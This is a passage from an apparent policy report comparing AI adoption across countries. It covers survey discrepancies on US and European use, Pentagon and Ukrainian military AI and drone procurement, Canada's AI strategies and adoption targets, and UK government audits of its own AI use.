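Differences in method probably account for most of the gap between Microsoft's figure and the survey's. Microsoft's method can miss people who use AI only through a phone app. The survey sets no time limit, so someone who uses a chatbot every few months can truthfully answer yes. Online respondents may also be keener on technology than the general public. But Bick and his co-authors found that their figures for ChatGPT use closely match those from surveys that recruit people by postal address, including people without internet access.

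Edison Research, a polling firm, also recruits its panel by address and random phone calls. Its estimate is even higher, with 65% of Americans using AI every week in mid-2026, according to PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly*. Weekly users can't outnumber all users, so the two surveys must define AI differently or one of the samples must be unrepresentative.

Estimates of use at work vary even more:

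- A Federal Reserve household survey in October 2025 found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job, according to The Washington Times (2026).
- The tracker behind the St. Louis Fed series put the share at 40.7% in November 2025 and 45.2% in May 2026, as Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports.
- Gallup found in February 2026 that half of employees used AI at work in some form and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

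Two surveys a month apart differ by about 16 points, roughly the gap between the United States and France in Microsoft's table. Forecasters who take the American figure from one survey and the French figure from another can therefore get very different results depending on which surveys they choose.

### The same questions in seven countries

Finding out whether Americans really use AI less requires asking people in several countries the same questions. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) did this for *Mind the Gap*, surveying about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries, the United States and six in Europe, in early 2026. In the United States, 43% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across the European countries. Britain had the highest European rate, at 36%, and Italy the lowest, at 26%.

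In Microsoft's late 2025 figures for the same seven countries, France is first at 44.0% and the United States is sixth, half a percentage point ahead of Italy. In the survey, the United States is first and France is in the bottom three with Germany and Italy.

The survey is evidence against one possible explanation for this conflict, that Americans use AI heavily at work but little elsewhere. Among workers, American use outside the job was 11% to 41% higher than in each of the European countries. The survey leaves out people without jobs, but France employs a smaller share of its working-age people than the United States does, so French workers would have to be very unrepresentative of the rest of their country for this omission to change the comparison.

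Microsoft's correction for people who opt out of sharing data can't explain the conflict either, because removing it would widen France's lead over the United States. The mobile estimate is a more likely cause, but Microsoft has not published enough to confirm this.

For this group of countries the survey is the better guide, because its questions, dates and weighting were the same everywhere. It also matters for the five top-ranked governments in the Oxford index, among which the low American user share produced the negative rank correlation. If the survey correctly puts the United States ahead of Britain, and Microsoft's figures are right for every other country, the United States ranked eighth or better in late 2025. Nobody has run the same survey in the United Arab Emirates, Singapore or Norway, so the evidence does not support ranking the United States first in the world.

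### Hours and firms

The American lead is larger in time spent using AI than in the share of workers who use it. Bick and colleagues asked users how many days they had used AI in the past week and for how long each day. They converted the answers into minutes, counting "15 to 60 minutes" as 37.5, for instance, and divided by hours worked. American workers used AI for 5.2% of all working hours. The share was about half that in Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden, and less than a third of the American share in Germany, France and Italy.

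AI's 5.2% share of working hours, divided by the 43% who use it, suggests that the average American user spends about 12% of working time with it, or nearly five hours in a 40-hour week. By May 2026 the share had reached 6.3%, according to Nordqvist. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026) summarises workers' estimates of the time they save, which come to 2.3% of all hours in the United States and 1.4% in Europe. People are poor judges of how much time they have saved, so the comparison between countries is more reliable than either number.

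Evidence on firms is harder to interpret. In early 2025, 7% of firms told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services. The EU average on a similar Eurostat question was 4%, and only Sweden and Austria were ahead of the United States.

Far more firms use AI for marketing, accounting or administration than for production. In the EU, 20% of firms used it for some purpose in 2025. The Census Bureau asked only about production at the time, so Bick and colleagues estimated US use for any purpose from European data. They fitted a line relating the two measures across European countries (the correlation is 0.86) and read off the value for the US production rate of 7%. That gave 34%, level with the Netherlands but below Denmark, Finland and Sweden, which were all above 35%.

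When the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, 17% of firms reported using AI, half the projection. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten staff does not close the gap. The Census question gives only a few examples of AI, while Eurostat's longer list probably reminds managers of systems they had forgotten. A separate survey of senior executives found that 78% of American firms use AI, but it included too many large firms, and the executives had just answered a question about their own use.

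| Measure | American figure | Verdict on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI user share, second quarter of 2026 | 33.0% | 21st in the world |
| Workers using AI, early 2026 | 43% | First of seven countries |
| Working hours with AI, early 2026 | 5.2% | First of seven, by a wide margin |
| Firms using AI in production, early 2025 | 7% | Behind only Sweden and Austria in Europe |
| Firms using AI for any purpose, 2025 | 17% measured, 34% projected | Below the EU average, or near the top |

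American workers and firms therefore use AI more than most of their European counterparts, as a forecast based on inputs such as compute would suggest, but compute is probably not the reason. Bick and colleagues estimated that differences in occupations, industries, firm sizes and demographics account for 55% of the gap among workers, or about six of the eleven percentage points. Differences in whether employers encourage staff to use AI account for nearly all the rest.

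### Cost and organisational change in armed forces

Soldiers, unlike workers, generally need permission to start using a chatbot. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed the best-known theory of why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others do not. His adoption-capacity theory has two variables. The first is financial, covering how much each unit costs and whether a civilian market already supplies the technology. The second is organisational, covering how far a force must change its training, careers and command structure to use the innovation well.

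| Cost | Organisational change | Who adopts |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few states, which gain a long lead |
| High | Low | Rich states, so the existing powers stay ahead |
| Low | High | Newer and more flexible forces, while established ones lag |
| Low | Low | Almost everyone, quickly |

Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise around aviation, so few states mastered them. Nuclear weapons were also expensive but required less reorganisation. Horowitz gives suicide bombing as an example of a cheap method that established organisations find hard to adopt.

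He estimates a force's capacity for change from how it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is. For example, a navy that sees its job as fighting with battleships will resist aircraft more than one that sees its job as controlling the sea. Age matters because old organisations accumulate people who can block a change.

AI is a mixed case. In his 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz argued that AI resembles the combustion engine or electricity more than a weapon, and that technology from civilian companies would probably spread to many armed forces. Software and small drones are cheap by military standards, but using thousands of drones takes new units, new training and a way to replace losses. The theory would then predict a weak advantage for a rich, old and very large force such as the American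 one. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, so he knows the problem firsthand but is not a detached judge of it.

Hindsight bias is as much a risk here as in Ding's account of diffusion, so a forecaster has to rate cost and organisational change before knowing the result.

### Strategies and Replicator

The Pentagon wrote an AI strategy in 2018, a strategy for adopting data and AI in 2023, and another AI strategy in January 2026. It also created a central AI office in 2018 and folded it into a larger one in 2022.

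In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's AI strategy documents lacked some features of a complete strategy, such as a full account of the resources needed. A separate GAO review that year counted at least 685 Pentagon AI projects, but that total doesn't show how many were in daily use. In December 2023 the GAO found that the Pentagon had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce and had no timetable for doing so, which meant it couldn't tell whether it had enough people to run the AI it buys.

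Replicator is a clearer test because it had a numerical target and a deadline. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The aim was to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The department gave the work to its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial companies, and planned to spend about $1 billion over two years, roughly 0.06% of the defence budget.

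By the August 2025 deadline the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems, according to press accounts and the Congressional Research Service. That was less than half of its target of "multiple thousands", even if the phrase meant only 2,000. Secrecy about some of the systems makes an exact count impossible. Press accounts blamed unfinished products, slow production and the difficulty of getting different companies' drones to work together. The programme then moved to a new group linked to Special Operations Command.

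Hicks's second aim was to find a faster way of buying that other programmes could copy. Replicator did better on this, making its first deliveries in May 2024, nine months after the announcement, whereas a major American weapon programme often takes a decade. But the target was for deliveries, so it included drones sitting in warehouses, and Soviet ministries counted robots in the same way.

Replicator partly fits Horowitz's theory. Money was not the main obstacle for a department with a budget above $800 billion, and no branch of the armed forces had units, training or a regular budget line ready for the drones. Slow production fits the theory less well, because it reflects the small size of the American drone industry more than resistance inside the armed forces. A forecaster would have needed to look at factories and military organisation, which counts of chips or researchers don't measure.

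### Fielding in 2026

The US military has adopted AI fastest in ordinary office software. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site where staff can use commercial chatbots, to about three million service members, civilians and contractors. By February 2026 it reported 1.1 million users, over a third of those eligible. Like Microsoft's measure, this count does not separate one-time visitors from daily users. The rapid uptake still fits the theory well, because a chatbot costs little and staff officers can use one without changing much about how they work.

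Maven took much longer. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to help analysts go through drone footage, and it later grew into a system that combines intelligence from many sources. In March 2026, nine years after the project began, Reuters reported that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered the department to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. That month Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war with Iran, said his forces were using several AI tools to sort through data and that people made the final decisions on targets. His statement is good evidence that the tools were in use in operations, but much weaker evidence of how well they worked.

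The Pentagon also bought and fielded drones faster after Replicator. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to treat small drones as consumable supplies, like ammunition, and let lower-ranking commanders buy them. The order called for every squad to have small attack drones by the end of fiscal year 2026. A follow-on programme, with about $1 billion, planned to buy 30,000 drones in its first phase. Separately, Central Command formed a unit with cheap long-range drones in December 2025 and used them against Iran less than three months later. Many of these drones have little AI in them, so the purchases are better evidence of how quickly the Pentagon can buy than of how much it uses AI.

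### Ukraine

Ukraine's economy is less than a quarter the size of the American defence budget. It has no leading AI company and very little computing power, so it would rank far below the United States on an index of AI inputs. Yet its officials say it produced around two million drones in 2024, and its forces were using AI-assisted drones in combat while the Pentagon was still choosing suppliers for Replicator.

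Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that Ukraine had bought about 10,000 AI-equipped drones in 2024, around 0.5% of all the drones it bought that year. People flew the rest by remote control. Even 10,000 was many times what the Pentagon's Replicator program delivered in two years. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of that year. The Pentagon paid for the kits while missing its own, far smaller target for Replicator.

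Ukraine changed how it buys as well as how much. The government sends money directly to brigades, which can choose their own drones instead of waiting for a central contract. Brave1, a state body set up in 2023, gives developers grants and connects them with military units. In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems, which gave drone operators their own commanders and career paths. Under a points scheme, units earn credit for confirmed strikes and spend it on equipment from an online catalogue, so suppliers learn quickly which products soldiers want.

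Feedback from users may matter most. Many manufacturers are a day's drive from the front, and their engineers talk to the crews who use the drones. They can hear about a failure the same day and send a changed version within weeks. An American supplier usually works from a written requirement, and may wait months for a test range and years for a budget decision. It learns mostly from exercises, in which little effort goes into defeating the drone.

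All of this supports Horowitz's emphasis on organisation, but the war is a competing explanation. Ukraine had much the same ministries before the full-scale invasion of 2022, and they were not known for fast procurement. Russia, with a far more centralised system, also came to use drones in huge numbers. Because two very different states made the same change after the invasion, the war probably explains much of the change.

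The United States has also bought quickly when its soldiers were dying. In 2007 the Pentagon made mine-resistant vehicles its top purchasing priority, and within two years it had sent more than 10,000 to Iraq and Afghanistan, even though it was the same old organisation, with many people able to block a change. But the vehicles cost far more than Replicator and required much less of the units that received them, so the episode shows that urgency speeds up buying but tells us little about how urgency changes the way a force fights.

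The two countries also needed different things. Ukraine's small drones fly short distances over land, while the Pentagon wanted systems for a possible war across the western Pacific. Ukrainian makers have relied heavily on Chinese parts, which American law bars from military drones. A country at war will also accept a product that often fails, because it may have nothing else. A peacetime force has to answer for training accidents and for stocks that become outdated before use.

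## Canada: the first national AI strategy and what followed

Canada is a better test of research talent and published strategies than China and the United States, which mostly test whether compute predicts AI use. Several of the researchers behind modern AI worked in Canada, and its 2017 strategy was the world's first by most accounts, including *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026). Yet in the strategy that replaced it, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), ministers conceded that innovation "has not yet translated into broad use".

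### A strategy for researchers

The 2017 federal budget gave the strategy C$125 million (about US$94 million at the time), according to Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The non-profit Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) ran the programme. It had C$86.5 million for research chairs, which pay leading researchers to work in Canada, according to The Logic's *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs*. The strategy also funded graduate training and three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

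The Commonwealth's *Pan Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists four objectives: more researchers and graduates, stronger links between the three cities, "global thought leadership" and a national research community. None is about firms, governments or the public using AI. Canadian researchers were in demand abroad, and the government wanted to keep them.

A second phase began in 2021, with C$443.8 million over ten years. About C$185 million of that was for helping firms develop and use AI, through the three institutes and five industry clusters. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) compares results with targets, most of them for March 2026:

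| Measure | Target | First count | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR chairs | 135 | 113 (2021–22) | 129 |
| Graduates supervised by chairs | 160 | 254 (2022–23) | 310 |
| Active partnerships | 250 | 314 (2021–22) | 357 |
| Research teams at the institutes | 150 | 175 (2021–22) | 360 |

Canada met three of these targets at the first count, so they were poor tests of the programme. Only the target for chairs required growth. The government also set targets for Canada's place on two AI indexes, the kind of incentive that Levy Yeyati warns about. Canada met the Tortoise target but missed the Stanford one. There was no target for the share of all Canadian firms using AI.

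Canada is still strong in AI research but has slipped at the very top. It ranked second in the world for AI papers per head in 2024. Its share of the top 0.5% of AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, and its rank fell from second to sixth. The evaluators attribute this to other countries adding researchers faster than Canada did. The group is so small that a few people changing jobs can noticeably shift the shares.

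### What Canadian firms report

In 2021, four years into the strategy, about 4% of Canadian firms with at least five employees used AI. The share had reached 7% by 2023, according to Statistics Canada's *Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use, 2023* (2024). Since 2024, a different survey has measured the share of firms that used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months. That share was 6.1% in spring 2024, 12.2% in 2025 and 19.2% in 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). Because the second survey includes firms with as few as one employee and the first does not, joining the two series would show a false drop between 2023 and 2024.

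AI use varies widely by industry, from 42.3% of firms in information and culture and 40.4% in finance to 9.2% in construction and 4.5% in agriculture, forestry and fishing. Only a quarter of the firms using AI, or about 5% of all firms, reported using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Workers report more use than firms do. In March 2026, just over a third had used generative AI in their main job during the past year, according to Global News' *1 in 3 Canadian workers have used generative AI tools, StatCan says*. Large employers account for a larger share of workers than of firms, and some staff probably use chatbots that their managers don't know about or don't count.

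Firms' plans were a poor predictor of AI adoption. In 2025, 14.5% of firms said they planned to use AI within a year. Li and Liu, in *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms*, add these firms to the 12.2% already using AI, which would have meant 26.7% by 2026. The government's new strategy treats 14.5% as the expected total. The actual figure was 19.2%, well below the first forecast and well above the second.

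The government describes a "major adoption gap" with Europe. It reports that about 8% of Canada's small and medium-sized firms use AI, compared with 18% in France, 26% in Germany and 29 to 42% in the leading Nordic countries. The Canadian figure can't come from the same survey as the government's 12% figure for all firms. Small and medium-sized firms are 99% of Canadian businesses, so if 8% of them used AI, the share for all firms could not exceed 9% even if every large firm used it. The European figures look like Eurostat's, which cover AI use for any purpose and leave out the smallest firms.

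The closest comparison is with the US Census Bureau's old question about using AI to produce goods or services. In early 2025, 7% of American firms said yes to it. That spring, 12.2% of Canadian firms reported using AI, but the Canadian question covered a year and the American one only two weeks. The rates would be equal if 57% of the Canadian firms that reported using AI had done so in the latest two weeks, which is plausible. On a similar Eurostat question, the EU average was 4%. Canadian firms therefore don't look clearly behind American ones, and they may be ahead of the EU average.

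Public use is also respectable. The government puts it at 37%, 15th in the world, apparently from Microsoft's estimates, which rank the United States 21st. Canada is near the top for AI research but uses AI about as much as an ordinary rich country. It is therefore weak evidence that strong research goes with low use, and better evidence that research strength does little to predict use in either direction.

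### Why research talent may not raise use

One explanation is that talented people leave Canada, or their work goes abroad. In the evaluators' survey, 61% of the chairs who replied had considered a post abroad, and the survey missed anyone who had already left. By the government's count, nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups have their headquarters in another country, and American companies dominate purchases of Canadian AI inventions.

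Even if Canada had kept every researcher, AI use might not have risen much, because firms can use models built abroad. Inventing a method at home brings jobs, taxes and influence, but gives local firms little advantage in using it. The exception is when a researcher works directly with users. The government gives the example of Ross Mitchell, a researcher at Amii, who created an AI note-taker now used by hundreds of emergency physicians in Alberta. There are too few researchers to do this across an economy.

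By 2024–25 the institutes had reached only 713 partners, while Canada has more than a million businesses with employees. Even if every partner had adopted AI because of the programme, the national share of businesses using AI would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. The institutes could not meet demand from small and medium-sized firms. Most partners that answered surveys said their AI abilities had improved, but only 20 to 30% answered, and firms that approach an AI institute already want to use AI.

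Small firms also have less help. Statistics Canada's 2026 survey compares them with large ones:

| | 1–4 employees | 100 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in the past year | 19.9% | 27.8% |
| Said AI was not relevant to the business | 41.4% | 21.3% |
| AI users that trained existing staff | 24.0% | 68.1% |
| AI users that hired people with AI skills | 8.2% | 32.8% |
| AI users that used outside consultants | 10.7% | 30.2% |

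The gap in use is modest, and the smallest firms use AI at a rate slightly above the national average. The gap in training and hiring is much larger, which suggests that many very small firms use AI without changing much else. A programme that trains doctoral students does little for a four-person roofing company. Ding's argument about ordinary engineers fits Canada in this respect, though such a company may need help with bookkeeping more than it needs an engineer.

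Unsuitable data is probably another obstacle, since Cette and colleagues found that it was holding back firms in European industries by 2025. In the Canadian survey, two in five firms said AI was not relevant to them, while 13.4% named cybersecurity or privacy as a barrier and 10.6% named cost. Some firms that see no relevance are right that AI has little to offer them, and others may not have seen a use that suits them, but the survey can't distinguish between the two groups.

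### The June 2026 strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the new strategy on 4 June 2026. The government had planned to publish it at the end of 2025, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). The main change is a separate target for adoption, which is meant to rise from 12% of businesses to 60% by 2034.

The strategy also funds adoption. The state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada is to provide C$500 million in financing for smaller firms to adopt AI tools. Regional development agencies are to receive another C$500 million to speed up adoption and commercialisation. Together, these sums are eight times the 2017 strategy's entire budget, but less than C$1,000 for each business with employees. The government also promises free basic AI training and C$200 million for AI projects that improve health.

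Research and compute remain large parts of the plan. The number of CIFAR chairs is to rise from 130 to nearly 200, and small and medium-sized firms are to get C$700 million of affordable computing. Computing subsidies help companies that build AI products far more than they help a roofer, who can already subscribe to a chatbot cheaply.

The government calls low AI literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on use. In one international study, Canada ranked 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust. But it ranks 15th for public use, so Canadians use AI more than people in most rich countries despite their low trust. In the same document, the government reports that 78% of firms not using AI see no benefit for what they sell, and calls this a problem of translation. That diagnosis fits the business survey better, and is a reason to prefer practical demonstrations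 to campaigns to build trust.

The 60% target is less ambitious than its 12% baseline suggests. A week after the announcement, Statistics Canada published the 19.2% figure, which made the baseline a year out of date. Getting from 19.2% to 60% in eight years takes 5.1 percentage points a year, less than the increases of 6.1 and 7.0 points in the previous two years. On the current trend, Canada would reach 60% around 2032 without any new policy. But growth usually slows as a technology spreads, and 40% of firms say AI is not relevant to them. Unless some of those firms change their minds, all the others would have to adopt AI to meet the target.

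Whether Canada meets its target could also depend on how it defines adoption. In one passage the government promises that 60% of businesses "will have adopted AI tools", which could include a single subscription. The government reports that nearly half of smaller firms' owners have already experimented with generative AI, so under a loose definition Canada would be most of the way to 60% today.

### What strategies do to inventors

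Canada is one country, and nobody can observe what would have happened there without a strategy. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, studies national AI policies in 42 countries using a stacked difference-in-differences design. It compares the change in inventors' output after their country adopts a policy with the change over the same years among inventors in countries without one, so that worldwide trends cancel out. Stacking means making a separate comparison for each adoption date and then combining them, so that countries that already have a policy don't serve as the baseline for later adopters.

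Liu and colleagues measured an AI patent's novelty by comparing its text with other AI patents from its cohort. Patents with little in common with the rest count as novel. They are riskier because they are more likely both to become breakthroughs and to receive no citations.

After their country adopted a national policy, inventors filed more novel patents, and these made up a larger share of their work. The number of patents they filed and the average citations per patent fell relative to those of inventors elsewhere, then recovered about three years after the policy, especially for breakthrough patents. For example, if inventors in a country with a new policy went from 2.0 patents a year to 2.2, while inventors elsewhere went from 2.0 to 2.5, the estimated effect would be −0.3, although output rose in both places.

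The results hold without the United States and China, and Liu and colleagues found little sign that output was already falling before the policies began. The comparison group is a weaker point because 68 countries had published strategies by the end of 2022, so those without one were increasingly countries with little AI research. The study also does not isolate the effect of publishing a strategy, because the policies in its data include funding programmes such as the American robotics initiative of 2011.

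These findings are about inventors' patents and don't measure AI use. A country could double its novel patents while its hospitals and shops used no more AI than before. After a country adopted a policy, a larger share of the citations to its AI patents came from researchers in other countries, which suggests that the benefits spread abroad. That is good for science, but it is no reason to expect more use at home.

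### What strategies contain

Most countries with an AI industry, and many without one, now have a national AI strategy. Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 countries and territories and found 95 national strategies published by the end of 2025, with 30 more in preparation. They coded the goals, methods and principles in 74 of the published strategies. Of these, 71 included support for research and 68 included ethical use of AI, but they varied much more on human rights goals and public participation.

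A feature that 71 of 74 strategies share is little help in ranking countries by future AI use, because it separates only three of them from the rest. Having a strategy could distinguish countries better in 2017, when only a few had published one, including Canada, China, Finland and the United Arab Emirates. Even then, the group included one government that was funding professors and another that was about to fund an entire industry.

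A strategy's content can matter more than its existence. Liu and colleagues found that the novelty and number of patents fell in many European countries after national policies were introduced. They suggest this could be because those countries relied on guidance and regulation, whereas the United States, for example, put more into research grants and fellowships. The evidence is suggestive at best, since European countries differ from the United States in many other ways, and it again concerns patents rather than deployment.

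### Which features make a strategy informative

A strategy is evidence about a government's future actions only if governments that intend to act write different documents from governments that don't. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of action after reading = odds before × (share of serious governments that write such a document ÷ share of unserious ones that do)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster gives a government a 50% chance of acting. If 95% of serious governments and 90% of unserious ones publish a strategy, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and seeing a strategy raises the probability of action to 51%. If 60% of serious governments and 15% of unserious ones attach a budget and name someone to answer for the result, the likelihood ratio is 4, and seeing both raises the probability to 80%.

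Four features should be demanding enough to separate the two groups. A budget takes money from other ministries. A named owner gives legislators someone to blame. A deadline makes delay visible, and published results let outsiders check the rest. A vision statement has none of these effects, and governments can easily copy one another's.

Canada's 2017 strategy had a budget of C$125 million, an organization in charge (CIFAR), a five-year term and annual reports, beginning with Strome (2019), *Annual Report of the CIFAR Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*. It was a good guide to how the government would hire and train researchers, but a forecaster who read it as a promise of wide AI use would have been wrong, because the money was for researchers. To predict use, these features need to apply to use itself. China's AI Plus plan sets a target for use but doesn't define what the target measures.

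The second phase gives some evidence that divided ownership slows delivery. CIFAR ran the chairs programme and came close to its target. The project to buy computing for AI researchers had C$40 million but needed agreement between a national computing body, the three institutes and the federal department, and most of its steps ran one to two years late. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada attributes the delay mainly to the number of parties involved and the shortage of equipment. Paying professors is also much easier than buying chips in a shortage, so divided ownership is only part of the explanation.

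The five industry clusters had agreements to spend C$48.0 million by March 2024 but had received C$21.2 million. Money a government has paid out predicts deployment better than money it has announced, and for most programmes the amount paid out is public within a year or two.

Replicator, the Pentagon's drone programme, had a budget, an owner and a deadline but still missed its target. These features make a plan easier to check and probably more likely to be delivered, but they don't guarantee success, and a few programmes are too small a sample to show how much they help. A better test would be to code each national strategy for the four features and compare the results with AI use several years later, holding income constant.

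By this standard the 2026 strategy is uneven. The bank and the regional agencies have clear jobs, but many promises begin with "Canada will" and name no department. The adoption target has a date but no interim milestones, so a minister might not have to explain a failure for eight years.

The target will also be harder to check because the business survey that supplied the 12% baseline has ended (Friesen, 2026, *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*). In the survey's last edition, 52.7% of firms had no plans to use AI. Statistics Canada will publish new business figures from 2027 under a programme called TechStat. If the new question covers any use of AI, as Eurostat's does, Canada's share could jump even if firms' use of AI stays the same. In the EU, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production.

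## The United Kingdom: national plans and the government's own use of AI

Like Canada, the United Kingdom has strong AI research, had an early AI strategy and later turned towards adoption. Unlike in most countries, auditors and parliamentary committees have examined how much AI the government itself uses, and the country does much worse in their assessments than in its other scores.

| Outcome | United Kingdom |
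|---|---|
| Government readiness, 2024 Oxford Insights index | 5th in the world |
| Use by working-age people, first quarter of 2026 | 42.2%, 8th in the world |
| Workers using generative AI, early 2026 | 36%, highest of six European countries |
| Government bodies with AI in use, autumn 2023 | 37% of 87 surveyed |

The second row uses Microsoft's figures, which put the United Kingdom only 0.1 points ahead of the Netherlands. The last row is the oldest and has no world rank, because few other governments have run a similar survey. British officials may use AI more than officials in countries without such a survey. The auditors' findings are therefore better evidence of what slows a government's adoption of AI than of how Britain compares with other countries.

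### Plans and delivery

The government published a ten-year National AI Strategy in September 2021. It aimed to invest in research and skills, spread AI across industries and regions, and regulate it well. Two and a half years later, the strategy for the government's own use of AI was still a draft, and auditors found that it did not specify which department was responsible.

In January 2025 the technology investor Matt Clifford produced the AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 recommendations, and ministers committed to carrying them out. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report, published a year later, counted 38 of the 50 as met. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that the government had met only half of those on regulation. The total also gives a published document the same weight as a working service. A sample of commitments gives a more mixed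 picture:

| Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Publish a compute strategy by spring 2025 | Published in July 2025 |
| Create an AI Growth Zone, with easier power and planning, at Culham in Oxfordshire | Designated with four others by January 2026; most of the building still to come |
| Expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030 | 21 exaflops in 2025, against a target of 420 |
| Spread AI diagnostic tools through the health service | In use for a third of chest X-rays by January 2026 |
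| Publish a roadmap for digital government in autumn 2025 | Published in early 2026 |

The UK government advertises a tenfold rise in computing capacity, from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The 2030 target is 420 exaflops, twenty times the 2025 level, so the earlier rise does not count toward that twentyfold increase.

Ministers also want Britain to be the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 group of rich democracies, but they have not said how they would measure this. According to Microsoft's figures, the share of people in Britain who use AI rose by 3.3 percentage points between late 2025 and early 2026, behind France (3.8) and Japan (3.4). Britain had the second-highest level of use in the group, after France. Neither result shows much about the plan's effect, because Britain already ranked eighth worldwide in late 2025, when most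 of the plan's programmes had barely started.

In October 2026 the Chancellor announced another package, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents as bringing AI to "every postcode". A month later Liz Kendall, who had been technology secretary when the government published its progress report, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that AI had not so far been a top priority for the government. She was arguing for more money and attention for AI in the next spending review, so she had a reason to stress the shortfall.

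### The audits

The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 government bodies about AI for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). About 32 of them, or 37%, had deployed it, and 70% were piloting or planning it. The bodies reported 74 uses already running, an average of just over two for each body that had deployed AI.

The survey is now three years old and predates most office chatbots. In *AI only works well if the foundations are strong*, an article about the NAO's later guidance, Gallagher (2026) wrote that by May 2026 government had moved beyond experiments and was starting to use AI in everyday work, but that many organisations still had outdated systems.

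The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who follow up the NAO's audits, took evidence in January 2025. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the committee found little evidence of successful use at scale and no systematic way for departments to learn from one another's pilots. It also found that public bodies had published only 33 records on the register where they are supposed to describe the algorithms that help them make decisions.

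### Old systems, missing staff and slow buying

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) estimated that 28% of central government systems in 2024 were legacy systems, meaning that the supplier no longer supports them, staff cannot update them, or they have become too costly or risky to keep. Such systems make AI harder to deploy. If a benefit claimant's records sit in three old databases with no modern connection between them, engineers have to connect them before an AI tool can summarise the claimant's file, and someone has to decide which address is correct when the three disagree. A trial can avoid this work by using a few hundred files that staff have copied and cleaned by hand, but a national service can't, so a successful pilot may give little idea of what the full service would cost.

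In the NAO's survey, 62% of bodies named access to good data as a barrier. The government had promised repair plans for its 72 riskiest old systems by 2025, but 21 of those systems still had no funding when the committee reported. Departments had also spent repair money on other things. In December 2025 the Treasury and the Government Digital Service, which runs shared technology for departments, were working together to stop this, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025).

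The 28% figure is uncertain. Computer Weekly (2025) reported that it was unknown how much old technology the government had. DSIT later told the committee that it could not rank the systems across government because its 2024 data was incomplete and out of date, and a system's severity score was a poor guide to how much inefficiency it caused.

AI may help repair the government's old systems. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), a summary of the same letter, describes a pilot at the environment department in which AI did nine months' work on old code in four weeks. Four more public bodies then adopted the method. Faster repairs would not settle who owns the data or which record is right, but a forecast that treats old systems as a fixed obstacle could soon be too pessimistic.

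Staffing has improved less. In 2024 about half of the digital and data jobs that the civil service advertised went unfilled. Technical architects, who design how systems fit together, earned about £30,000 a year less than their private-sector counterparts. Digital staff were 5.4% of the civil service, compared with 8–12% in private industry. In July 2026 Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior official, still put the share at about 5%. The target is 10% by 2030, which would require roughly 27,000 more digital staff in four years if the civil service stays at its present size of about 550,000. Mian (2026) also told the committee that the government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills.

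Government purchasing rules suited large one-off purchases, while suppliers had moved to subscriptions. Witnesses told the committee that a few large companies dominated the market and that departments risked becoming dependent on one of them. DSIT replied that its main purchasing list for AI now covers 598 suppliers, 85% of them small or medium-sized. The list shows which suppliers may bid, but not which ones win contracts or how long a purchase takes.

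### The government's replies

In June 2025 the government agreed with all 13 of the committee's recommendations and set a date for each (HM Treasury, *Treasury Minutes*, 2025). Eleven months later it had changed several of those dates (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026).

| Recommendation | Original date | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure what old systems cost | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
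| Track money for repairing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Set out how to buy AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Explain how to close the skills gap | March 2026 | Done on 11 May 2026 |
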